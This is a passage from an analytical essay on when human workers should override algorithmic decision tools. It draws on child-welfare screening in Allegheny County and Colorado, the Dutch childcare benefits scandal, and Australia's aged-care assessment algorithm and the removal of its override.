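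Workers did not simply follow the tool. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been the same. Investigators, who do not see the scores, then opened cases for more than half of the families they visited in this range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had evidently picked up real differences between the families.

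They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. In the first version of the tool, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" label, which a supervisor could still override. Supervisors closed 34% of the reports with this label without an investigation. Among reports that had received the label by mistake, they closed 43%. A false alarm therefore made an override more likely, but the county still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled reports. (Cheng and colleagues put the overall override rate at 21%, using corrected scores and data up to May 2018.)

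The workers did pay some attention to the tool. After its launch they investigated about the same share of reports as before, roughly 45%, but the rate for reports that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. The rate for these reports was about the same whatever score the workers saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score had caused the rise, the rate should not have risen for reports with falsely low scores. The tool may instead have prompted workers to study family histories more closely. Errors that large were uncommon, though, so the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

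De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers coped. They had the caller's account, access to the correct records in the county database, and time to read them. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also showed only a score, without the facts behind it. A list of those facts might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the original records.

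The workers may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. A caseworker who has read the records and made a recommendation before running the tool can avoid its mistake by keeping that recommendation. This protects the family but gives nobody a reason to look for the fault, which lasted almost a year and a half. The study also measures errors against the corrected score, which comes from records the workers could read themselves. It is good evidence that people can make up for software that misreads a file, but it does not show that they improve on a correctly calculated score.

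### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if investigations had depended on the score alone. They assumed that every report scoring 15 or more, the range the tool labelled high risk, would have led to an investigation. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) recalculates the results using better data that the county later supplied. The table shows the share of children whose reports led, or would have led, to an investigation.

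| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Workers who see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The rule in the first row would have investigated about 58% of children, while the workers investigated about 47%, so part of the difference may come from where the researchers set the threshold, as in the Dane County bail trial. But the rule in the second row would have investigated only 26%, and its gap is still larger than the workers'. The workers' overrides therefore narrowed the gap that the score would have produced, though the amount depends on the threshold. In bail, by contrast, *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites evidence that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants.

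To find out how the workers did this, Cheng's team watched and interviewed 13 of them in 2021. Several said that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public agencies and too little to the current allegation. In one case, the tool gave a score of 20 to a family with many earlier reports and heavy use of public mental health services. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. In another, the tool recommended not investigating a mother accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medication. The caseworker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before. Both cases would be missing-fact exceptions if the workers were right that the score did not properly account for the current situation.

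Black families in the county tend to have more recorded contact with public agencies, so discounting that history narrows the racial gap even if nobody intends it. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Five caseworkers did consider race, but they treated it as a reason to question a report because they believed people report Black families too readily. Staff also discussed doubtful cases with one another, which may have limited the effect of individual prejudices.

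These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the table, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers also showed the workers statistics on the racial gap before asking about it, which may have encouraged the workers to give reasons that reflected well on them.

### Whether a smaller gap means better decisions

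Whether the workers' smaller racial gap in investigation rates is an improvement depends on which children they left out and which they added. A lottery would give Black and white children the same chance of an investigation, but it would be a terrible way to protect them.

The evidence from Allegheny County on whether the score or the workers were more accurate is weak. Cheng and colleagues first found that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With better data, the
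figures were 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data which was more accurate.

The measure is also doubtful because it counts an investigation as correct if the child later left home or was reported again within two months, and the decision to investigate affects both outcomes. Workers objected that a second report may concern something unrelated, or come from a divorced parent in a feud. They were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs, rather than predicting what the county would do over the next two years.

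Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examine whether decisions changed when the tool was introduced. In 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 percentage points from an initial 10.9. This drop is larger than the one in the table, probably because the study starts its comparison five years earlier and counts reports instead of children. Between Black and white children who were equally likely to need foster care if left at home, the estimated gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7, which suggests that the tool reduced unfair differences and not only justified ones.

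Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, which the county investigates by default. The default seems to have worked largely by adding investigations of high-risk white families whom screeners had previously passed over. Reports that staff closed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months also fell, from 1.5% to 1.2% of all reports about white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those about Black families. Both groups of studies could be right, because the workers' overrides kept the gap smaller than the score alone would have made it, while the default restrained workers who had previously treated similar families differently.

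Rittenhouse and her co-authors treat placement in foster care as a sign of real danger, but the child-protection system decides which children are placed. If investigators are quicker to seek the removal of Black children, the measure will make Black families look more dangerous than they are. Hospital records avoid much of this problem.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hospital records in a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, they could see scores only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score used past records to predict removal from home and did not account for the current allegation, which the team heard first. The tool made no recommendation, and no score triggered an investigation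 by default.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index that combined injuries with five other hospital measures also improved, by an amount that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, again if the tool had no effect. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not how to combine them. The results are encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

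The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not they saw the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high scorers more often. Many high scorers were already well known to the agency, which in the previous year had investigated 30% of the children with the top score, so another visit might have added little.

The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and 6% when it had not. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate also had somewhat less hospital-recorded harm afterwards. These teams wrote more often in their notes about siblings and custody, and paid more attention to whether a concern was new. The improvement was almost entirely in complicated cases,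 such as those with uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history and left them more attention for the current allegation. This would also explain why the tool's arrival in Allegheny County changed decisions even for families whose displayed scores were wrong.

The trial tested the value of showing teams a score, but it did not directly test the value of letting them override it, because the score alone never decided which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated automatic decisions by assuming that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the simulated results were no better than those of teams who saw the score and decided freely. A default like Allegheny County's would probably also have gained little,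 because the top-scoring children whom these teams chose not to investigate later had only slightly more hospital-recorded harm than the average child in the trial.

### What the screeners had

The screeners in both counties had especially useful information from callers, whose accounts were recent and specific. The score either omitted this information or, in the Allegheny workers' view, reflected it poorly. Staff could check the accounts against the records and, in Allegheny County, send a colleague to visit the family before deciding. Someone in the room also had the authority to act on what they learned. Reviewers of automated decisions elsewhere often have little information beyond the software's own file, and many miss the software's errors.

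Rittenhouse and her co-authors note that the Allegheny screeners almost never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, so they had little chance to discover which of their overrides were mistakes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners in child welfare followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions before the tool arrived. If they do so because they have never worked without a score, the county's protection against faulty software will weaken as senior staff leave, unless new screeners first learn to judge reports unaided.

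## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Allegheny County's screeners, front-line staff at the Dutch tax authority had no power to act on what callers told them. For years the authority made parents repay whole years of childcare benefit over small gaps in their paperwork, and the country's highest administrative court backed it. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation.

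### How a small gap became a large debt

Under a law passed in 2005, parents bought care from a registered nursery or childminder, and the state paid a share of the cost that depended on their income. The tax authority paid in advance, using the parents' own estimate for the coming year, and checked very little at that stage. Parents had to pay the rest and keep bank statements to prove it.

The Dutch parliament requested an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. According to the resulting *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), the authority reclaimed the entire year's allowance if a later check found a discrepancy and neither the parent nor the childminder could prove the hours of care or the parent's contribution. It did this even to parents who had acted in good faith. Demands could go back five years, and some families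 had received about €30,000 a year.

In an invented example, a nursery charges €12,000 a year, the state advances €10,000 and the mother owes the remaining €2,000, but she has proof of paying only €1,500. A proportionate response might be to reclaim about €500. The authority would have reclaimed the full €10,000, or €50,000 if the same gap appeared in each of five years, even though the advance had already gone to the nursery.

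### Statute, reading, courts, software and management

The statute left little room for leniency. The Council of State, which advises on bills and contains the highest administrative court, warned parliament not to pass it without a hardship clause, which would let officials or judges make exceptions in cases of hardship. The Council for the Judiciary objected that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament included only a narrow clause covering the assets test, which did not help parents with missing receipts.

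The statute did not require the all-or-nothing approach. Article 26 required parents to repay the full amount to be recovered after an allowance was revised, but it did not require that amount to be the whole year's allowance. In 2009, the government's lawyer advised the authority to set a lower allowance for parents who had not paid their share, and then to assess each case individually, but the authority adopted the stricter reading.

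Some parents won in the lower courts, but the authority appealed and the Council of State sided with it. Dutch general administrative law requires that the harm a decision does not be disproportionate to its purpose. The Council of State held that this principle did not apply because the childcare legislation gave officials no discretion. On 23 October 2019 it reversed its position and applied the principle to the same legislation, although parliament had not changed Article 26. The judges could therefore have adopted this reading years earlier. As the Venice Commission points out, they had already weighed proportionality in other disputes about income-related allowances.

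The reversal also changed what the parents were entitled to. The mother in the example had needed a hardship exception that nobody would grant. After the reversal, her case was a system error because the authority had misapplied the rule, and the state owed everyone in her position a correction.

From 2011, the tax authority used a risk model to help decide whom to check. The model had learned from correct and incorrect applications, and nationality was one of its many indicators. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful. Unlike the software in Australia's Robodebt scheme, however, the model did not set the size of the debts. A fair model would have changed which families were checked, but any family that failed a check would still have had to repay the whole year's benefits. A proportionate repayment rule would not have stopped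 the model from discriminating, but far fewer people would have been ruined.

Management made matters worse. In 2013 the public learned that a criminal ring had been bringing people to the Netherlands to claim housing and healthcare subsidies and then leave. Under political pressure, the tax authority set up an anti-fraud team, which assumed that 80% of the benefit recipients it investigated were "bad". In its best-known case, the team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used one childminding agency, and found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. The label was unjustified in 94% of these cases, often because nobody had recorded a proper reason or any clear evidence.

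Case managers warned about the effects, but senior managers either ignored the warnings or never received them. In 2017 the authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, described the problems in an internal memo. Parliament did not see the full text until December 2020.

The Venice Commission relied largely on a parliamentary inquiry and says it cannot establish the causes. Still, the all-or-nothing reading of the law looks like the most important one, since without it neither a biased model nor an overzealous anti-fraud team could have turned a €500 gap into a €10,000 debt. Both the authority's managers and the judges could have dropped that reading.

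### People without the power to make an exception

Parents could phone a call centre, lodge an objection with the tax authority and then go to court, so the process was not fully automated. But a call-centre worker who heard a mother explain the missing €500 had the information needed for an exception and no authority to grant one. Local social services, which might have known the family, had lost their role when the 2005 law gave it to the tax authority. Internal instructions from 2013 also seem to have barred staff from helping the parents under investigation.

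Human review does not protect people if the institution reads the law as giving reviewers no power to make exceptions. Another reviewer would have checked the same receipts, applied the same reading and confirmed the same debt. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, but having an official sign each demand would not have helped these parents.

Even officials with some discretion may not use it if they expect to be overruled. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) notes earlier research suggesting that officials decide partly by anticipating which decisions their superiors or the digital system will confirm. Before 2019, a Dutch caseworker who wanted to be lenient could expect no support from managers or the Council of State.

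### Did discretion pass to the system's designers?

The Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described this kind of agency years before the scandal. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, they argue that computers move discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. They limit the claim to large offices that make thousands of routine legal decisions, and one of their two main examples is the Dutch student grants office.

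At first the office was a street-level bureaucracy in Lipsky's sense. Officials often knew the students and used their own judgement to set grants, which could mean giving a woman less because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed each decision and the official usually pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. By the time they wrote, the office was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, where software handles a routine case from start to finish and an official reviews the case only if the student objects.

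Somebody still has to turn the law into code and decide what its vague terms mean. The student grants system, for example, contained one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which a court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis also warned of "digital rigidity". Dutch drivers used to have a chance of a lower fine if they could prove that a traffic sign had been missing, but the automated system introduced in 1990 ended that. The remedies Bovens and Zouridis proposed included hardship clauses, panels of clients and public access to the decision rules. The Dutch parliament added a broader hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, 18 years after their paper.

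In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) largely stood by the thesis and extended it to data analysts, who work out which kinds of cases are risky. They also cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar that partly contradicts the thesis, because it found that front-line staff kept some room for interpretation, though computerisation hid this from the rest of the organisation.

The childcare benefits scandal partly fits Bovens and Zouridis's thesis. Caseworkers had little power, and the decision to let a model use nationality affected people whom its designers never met. But the most damaging choice was how to interpret a statute, and lawyers and managers could have applied that interpretation with paper files. The government's lawyer had advised against it two years before the risk model was introduced. The thesis can account for this because Bovens and Zouridis count legal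 policy staff among the new holders of discretion, but it then becomes a claim about central offices as much as about computers.

De Boer and Raaphorst tested a related prediction by surveying 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority in 2018. Only 82 used a new system called INSPECT, which produced a verdict from the available data and the inspector's own observations. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. The researchers expected INSPECT users to feel they had less discretion and therefore to apply rules more strictly, pay less attention to other people's views, and do less to explain rules and weigh mitigating circumstances.

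INSPECT users felt more constrained and were stricter about rules than non-users. But they paid more attention to the views of others, such as fellow inspectors, and were about as willing to explain rules and weigh circumstances. Their feeling of having less discretion did not explain why they were stricter.

These results are weak evidence either way. None of the correlations with using INSPECT was above 0.13, and a single survey question measured how much discretion inspectors felt they had. Even if the system had no effect, differences as large as those in felt discretion and attention to others would arise by chance 6% or 7% of the time. The researchers also did not assign inspectors to the system at random. The survey still suggests that automation need not stop officials from considering circumstances, at least when they still visit the premises and add their own observations.

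### Compensation in 2026

Almost all of the 69,577 parents who applied for compensation had an assessment by the end of 2025. Recognised victims receive damages of 25% of the amount they lost out on, plus €500 for every half-year the problem lasted, with a minimum of €30,000. About 60% received the minimum, and the average was about €40,400. The government has budgeted roughly €11.3 billion for the whole operation, according to official answers to parliament republished by berthub.eu.

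Parents can also claim for further damage, such as illness. A foundation that handles many of these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge. By October 2026 the government was expected to miss the target, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

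The state's liability may also grow. In the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a ruling published on 25 November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

### Would a hardship clause bring back unfairness and delay?

The Council for the Judiciary's objection to a hardship clause was serious. If officials may make exceptions, many people will ask for one, and different officials will give different answers. The compensation scheme shows how hard it is to judge tens of thousands of cases individually. By the end of 2025, the Ministry of Finance had received 19,903 objections to compensation decisions and completed 11,200. It upheld, at least in part, 37% of the objections on which it issued a formal decision. The agency recognised about 14,740 parents as victims only after they had failed a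 quick first check and then had a fuller assessment in which they could tell their story.

The agency may also have granted victim status to many parents who were not victims. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received this status, which delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That would be nearly half of all recognised parents. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

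These problems are only partly an argument against hardship clauses. The agency had to reconstruct events from many years earlier, whereas an official with a hardship clause could have asked for the missing receipt when the first demand went out. The €30,000 minimum, itself a fixed rule, made it expensive to recognise a parent wrongly and gave people with weak claims a strong reason to apply.

The number of requests for exceptions also depends on how harsh the rule is. If the authority had reclaimed only €500 from the mother in the example, she would have had little reason to ask for one. The Council of State's new reading in 2019 applied to every parent, including those who would never have asked for leniency, which a hardship clause alone could not have done. A clause is still useful for the cases that a better rule gets wrong. The Venice Commission accepts that a very general clause can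 produce many disputes and leave judges to make policy, so it recommends tailoring each clause to its law.

Officials already have a narrow power of this kind for late claims, which they accept or refuse after weighing the interests involved. Between 1 April and 1 June 2026, 286 parents applied for further compensation after the deadline, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen. That is few enough for a supervisor to compare the decisions and check whether similar parents get similar answers.

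## Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australian aged-care assessors are in much the same position as the Dutch call-centre workers. They question older people who want subsidised help at home and enter the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then sets the level of funding. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have not been allowed to change that level, even if they think it is wrong. The government had planned to let them override it.

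### From answers to a funding level

The assessor asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and can use any of the tool's 11 built-in clinical tests, which cover areas such as memory, movement and continence. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and briefing papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes how the algorithm uses the answers. The algorithm starts with what the person can and cannot do, then considers how far existing help already meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others like it.

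In an invented example, two widowers both need help to shower and cook. One has a daughter next door who helps with both, so the algorithm counts more of his needs as met. The other lives alone and is losing his memory, which may count as a compounding factor and put him on a higher level. The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out how the algorithm treats abilities and existing help, but not the equations for compounding factors.

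A separate algorithm gives people in Support at Home, the main home-care programme, a priority category such as urgent or high, which affects how long they wait. A mistake can leave someone with too little care or make them wait too long for the right amount.

Legally, an official called an assessment delegate still decides the funding level, but must apply the criteria in the Rules. The department reads those criteria as permitting only the level the algorithm gives.

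According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the algorithm is based on estimates by experts, who used people's answers to judge how much support they would need. Such a formula may be more consistent than the experts it imitates, as Dawes found. But Open Forum says nobody has studied how well this tool's results predict the services people use or how they fare, so its error rate is unknown. The error rate of the assessors who would overrule it is also unknown.

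Open Forum also warns that errors in the 11 tests compound. If each test independently misjudged 5% of people, 43% of those who took all 11 would get at least one wrong result. The actual effect is probably smaller, because assessors use only the tests a case requires and one wrong result will often leave the funding level unchanged. People close to the boundary between two levels are most at risk of being placed in the wrong one.

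### How the planned override disappeared

In 2021 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, recommended a single assessment process for aged care. The department ran a three-month trial from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It had not yet decided to what extent a person would keep final responsibility for funding decisions, and expected further testing to help it decide.

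The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data. Taylor Fry examined whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in its first year. It did not review the model itself, and it said that whether the system could operate without a human decision-maker was outside its scope. It also said it was prudent to run such systems for a period before they affect funding.

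The data had some gaps. Assessors used the scales for incontinence or depression in fewer than 3% of assessments, probably because few people met the conditions for using them. They also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department stressed their importance.

Officials later told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The department had also planned to use the trial data for budget costings. Spending is easier to forecast with a fixed formula than with thousands of individual judgements, but this does not show that cost was the reason for removing the override.

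Assessors had expected an override. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised one, and HelloCare (2026) reports that the department withdrew it without public consultation. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

Less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still exchanging example cases and discussing a problem of legal authority by email. The department blacked out most of these emails before releasing them, partly on grounds of legal privilege, so its lawyers' advice remains secret.

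On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department issued a new edition of the assessment manual. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone between levels of ongoing home support. Officials presented this as a clarification in their notes for phone calls to assessment organisations. A question in the same notes referred to "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

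The override button stayed in the software, but assessors who use it must give a reason. The department said it would monitor assessors and raise any use outside the guidance with their employers.

In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026), a member of the Senate committee that scrutinises such rules, objected that the ban on overrides appeared in a user guide, while the relevant rule, 81-10, did not mention them. The department holds that a rule prescribing the criteria for every level leaves no room for a different result, whether or not it mentions overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that assessors had no authority to substitute their own decision. Scarr's complaint is stronger as a point about scrutiny, because his committee had examined the Rules without any suggestion that assessors would lose the power to override.

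### The case for a fixed result

The government mainly argues that aged-care money is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. Two people who give the same answers get the same funding, whoever assesses them. This matters when about half a million assessments are expected this year. If assessors could override the tool, they would probably decide similar cases differently, as American federal judges did under advisory sentencing guidelines.

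If the budget is fixed, an exception that gives one person more money leaves less for others. Suppose a budget supports 1,000 people at an average of $30,000 a year. If assessors move 150 of them up a level, at an extra $8,000 each, they spend $1.2 million that could have supported 40 more people. An assessor who visits a frail client at home has a strong reason to be generous, but never meets the 40 people who stay on the waiting list as a result.

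The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, also argues that the new system is fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. In The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), he compares a median wait for assessment of under a month with earlier waits of up to ten months, but a median is not comparable with a maximum. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* gives a better baseline, an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals in October 2025. Waits have probably fallen, but by much less than the minister's comparison implies. In any case, an assessor would use an override after the assessment, so allowing overrides need not make people wait longer to be assessed.

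The argument from consistency is more persuasive, but it depends on the answers capturing what matters. Two people can give the same answers today and have very different needs in three months.

### Complaints, reviews and motor neurone disease

Motor neurone disease progressively paralyses the muscles, so someone who can still walk at the assessment may soon need constant help. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to identify rapidly worsening cases as urgent. In April 2026 the charity MND Australia described the harm to patients in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*. On 3 June the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease.

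If the tool gave too little weight to the speed of decline, these were missing-fact exceptions with the same cause. A new rule was a sensible fix, though it does not help people with other conditions that progress just as fast.

Complaints about the tool go well beyond this disease. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Older Persons Advocacy Network spoke of hundreds of complaints. Providers benefit financially when their clients receive more funding, so their examples need independent checking. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, a government watchdog, has no such interest, and its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the features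 that may be undermining the programme's aim of helping people stay at home.

People can ask the department to review a funding decision within 28 days of receiving it. The opposition politician Batt, in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, reports 989 requests in the tool's first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about fourteen times as many per month. Still, only roughly one in 200 assessments would have led to a request, assuming half a million assessments a year, or about 208,000 in five months. Neither figure measures the error rate, since many people who are ill or confused will not ask for a review even if the result is wrong.

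Liao reports that the department had finalised 606 of the requests by early June. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed or set it aside in 132, so applicants succeeded in 59% of these 224 cases. Another 215 applicants withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. These figures do not account for the other 65 finalised requests. The success rate shows that the system makes mistakes, but people with strong cases were probably more likely to apply and persist. Reviewers presumably have to follow the same Rules as delegates, so they can correct wrong answers on the form but cannot make an exception when the answers are right.

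Complaints and reviews also cannot establish whether the algorithm is too strict on average, because hardly anyone complains of getting too much care. Open Forum suspects that the algorithm sets funding systematically lower than experts would. A study could test this by having experts reassess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result.

### An override that only raises funding

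On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it together. The bill would also require decision notices to be more transparent about the tool's role, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment. It had not changed the law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no power to substitute a decision.

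Accounts differ on whether assessors could use the override to lower a result as well as raise it. Aged Care Insite reports that assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, which would allow only increases. Liao describes a general power to vary a result that assessors consider wrong in their clinical judgement, which would also allow reductions.

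When an override can only raise funding, a wrong one counts in the break-even condition as a cost in public money, but it never directly takes away anyone's care. People being assessed can also speak frankly to an assessor who can't reduce what the algorithm gives them.

The disadvantage of allowing only upward overrides is that they raise spending even when assessors' judgement is no better than the algorithm's. Suppose assessors disagree with the algorithm about 200 people in every 1,000, and would move half of them up a level and half down. If they can override in both directions, total spending stays about the same. If they can only raise funding, 100 people get more, which costs $800,000 at $8,000 a level without making the results any more accurate.

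A government might reasonably accept that cost to avoid leaving frail people without enough help. Unless it limited the number of overrides, it would have to increase the budget, cut funding at each level or make people wait longer. The Senate's bill makes most sense if the algorithm's errors are mainly underestimates of need, as the bill's sponsors believe, but the evidence for that comes largely from complaints.

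### Robodebt and the Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman warned agencies about this kind of problem in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), published shortly before the tool's launch. The paper arose from one man's complaint and argued that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. The Ombudsman's report on the aged-care tool followed on 26 October 2026.

According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained to the public how answers lead to results. The Weekly Times reports that the department launched the tool without a meaningful risk assessment. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt.

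Robodebt was an automated scheme Australia used from 2015 to 2019 to find overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would calculate an income of $1,000 for every fortnight and could demand repayment of benefits the person had been entitled to. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so these debts were system errors.

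Several critics have compared the tool to Robodebt. In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The comparison is weak on legality, because Robodebt broke the law, whereas the Aged Care Rules prescribe how to set the funding level. It is stronger on openness and oversight, the subjects of the two recommendations. One was that agencies that automate decisions should provide a route to review, explain the system in plain language and publish its rules and algorithms, and the other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

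In an email of 19 October 2025, a departmental official wrote that independent scrutiny would be possible because the algorithm was "not a black box model". Its equations are simple enough for an expert to follow, but outside experts need to see them first, and the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use that information to reproduce the results.

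The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The findings therefore concern how the department ran the system, and would hold even if the algorithm were highly accurate. They provide little evidence that assessors would choose better funding levels.

In its response, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to improve the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Critics go further and say the algorithm was never trialled. Both claims can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for building a classification system, but did not test a finished algorithm that decided people's funding without an override.

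The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The clinical test is reasonably specific, since a delegate could point to a fact about the person's condition and explain why it changes the care required. The best-interests test is much looser because more funding is in almost every frail person's interests, so delegates who applied it literally could raise nearly anyone's level. A workable law would need to define what makes one person's claim stronger than others' with the same answers.

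The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations but only noted this one. Rae said human oversight had always existed because a person carries out every assessment. The assessor affects the result by deciding how to record the answers, but cannot act on a relevant fact that the algorithm leaves out or underweights.

### Escalation and other remedies

The government's alternative is an escalation pathway for people whose complex conditions the tool cannot properly assess. Parliament has legislated for the pathway, which is due to start on 11 January 2027. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable for a person and a delegate in the department agrees, the department can use what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". This goes further than the version Liao described earlier, in which assessors could change the system's inputs but the algorithm still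 decided the funding.

The department can also correct mistakes in an assessment or change the algorithm. The table compares these remedies with an override by assessors.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost | Consistency | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor override | Immediate | Little staff time, but possibly much higher spending on care | Depends on the assessor | Missing facts, and hardship if the law allows it |
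| Central escalation | Depends on the queue | Specialist staff for each case | Better, because a small team can compare cases | Missing facts in complex cases that assessors refer |
| Correcting the answers | Fairly quick if someone spots the mistake | Low | High | System errors caused by wrong answers |
| Better algorithm | Slow to develop, then immediate | High at first, then low for each case | Highest | Missing facts and hardship that recur |

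Escalation seems well suited to unusual conditions, but it could easily become a bottleneck. If assessors referred 1% of half a million assessments a year, the department would receive about 96 cases a week. From November 2025 to early June 2026 it finalised only about 20 reviews a week. A person with a fast-moving illness could deteriorate badly while waiting. The department also manages the programme and has publicly defended the algorithm, so its delegates may be reluctant to agree that the tool is unsuitable. Publishing how many referrals they accept, and how long each takes, would help outsiders judge whether the pathway works.

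Correcting answers is the least controversial remedy. Delegates already have 42 days after a decision to request a correction. Better assessments would also prevent some errors. Two former assessors interviewed for Egan's (2026) *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* described corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic workloads. If an assessor misses a client's memory loss because a phone call was rushed, even a perfect algorithm will be using the wrong facts.

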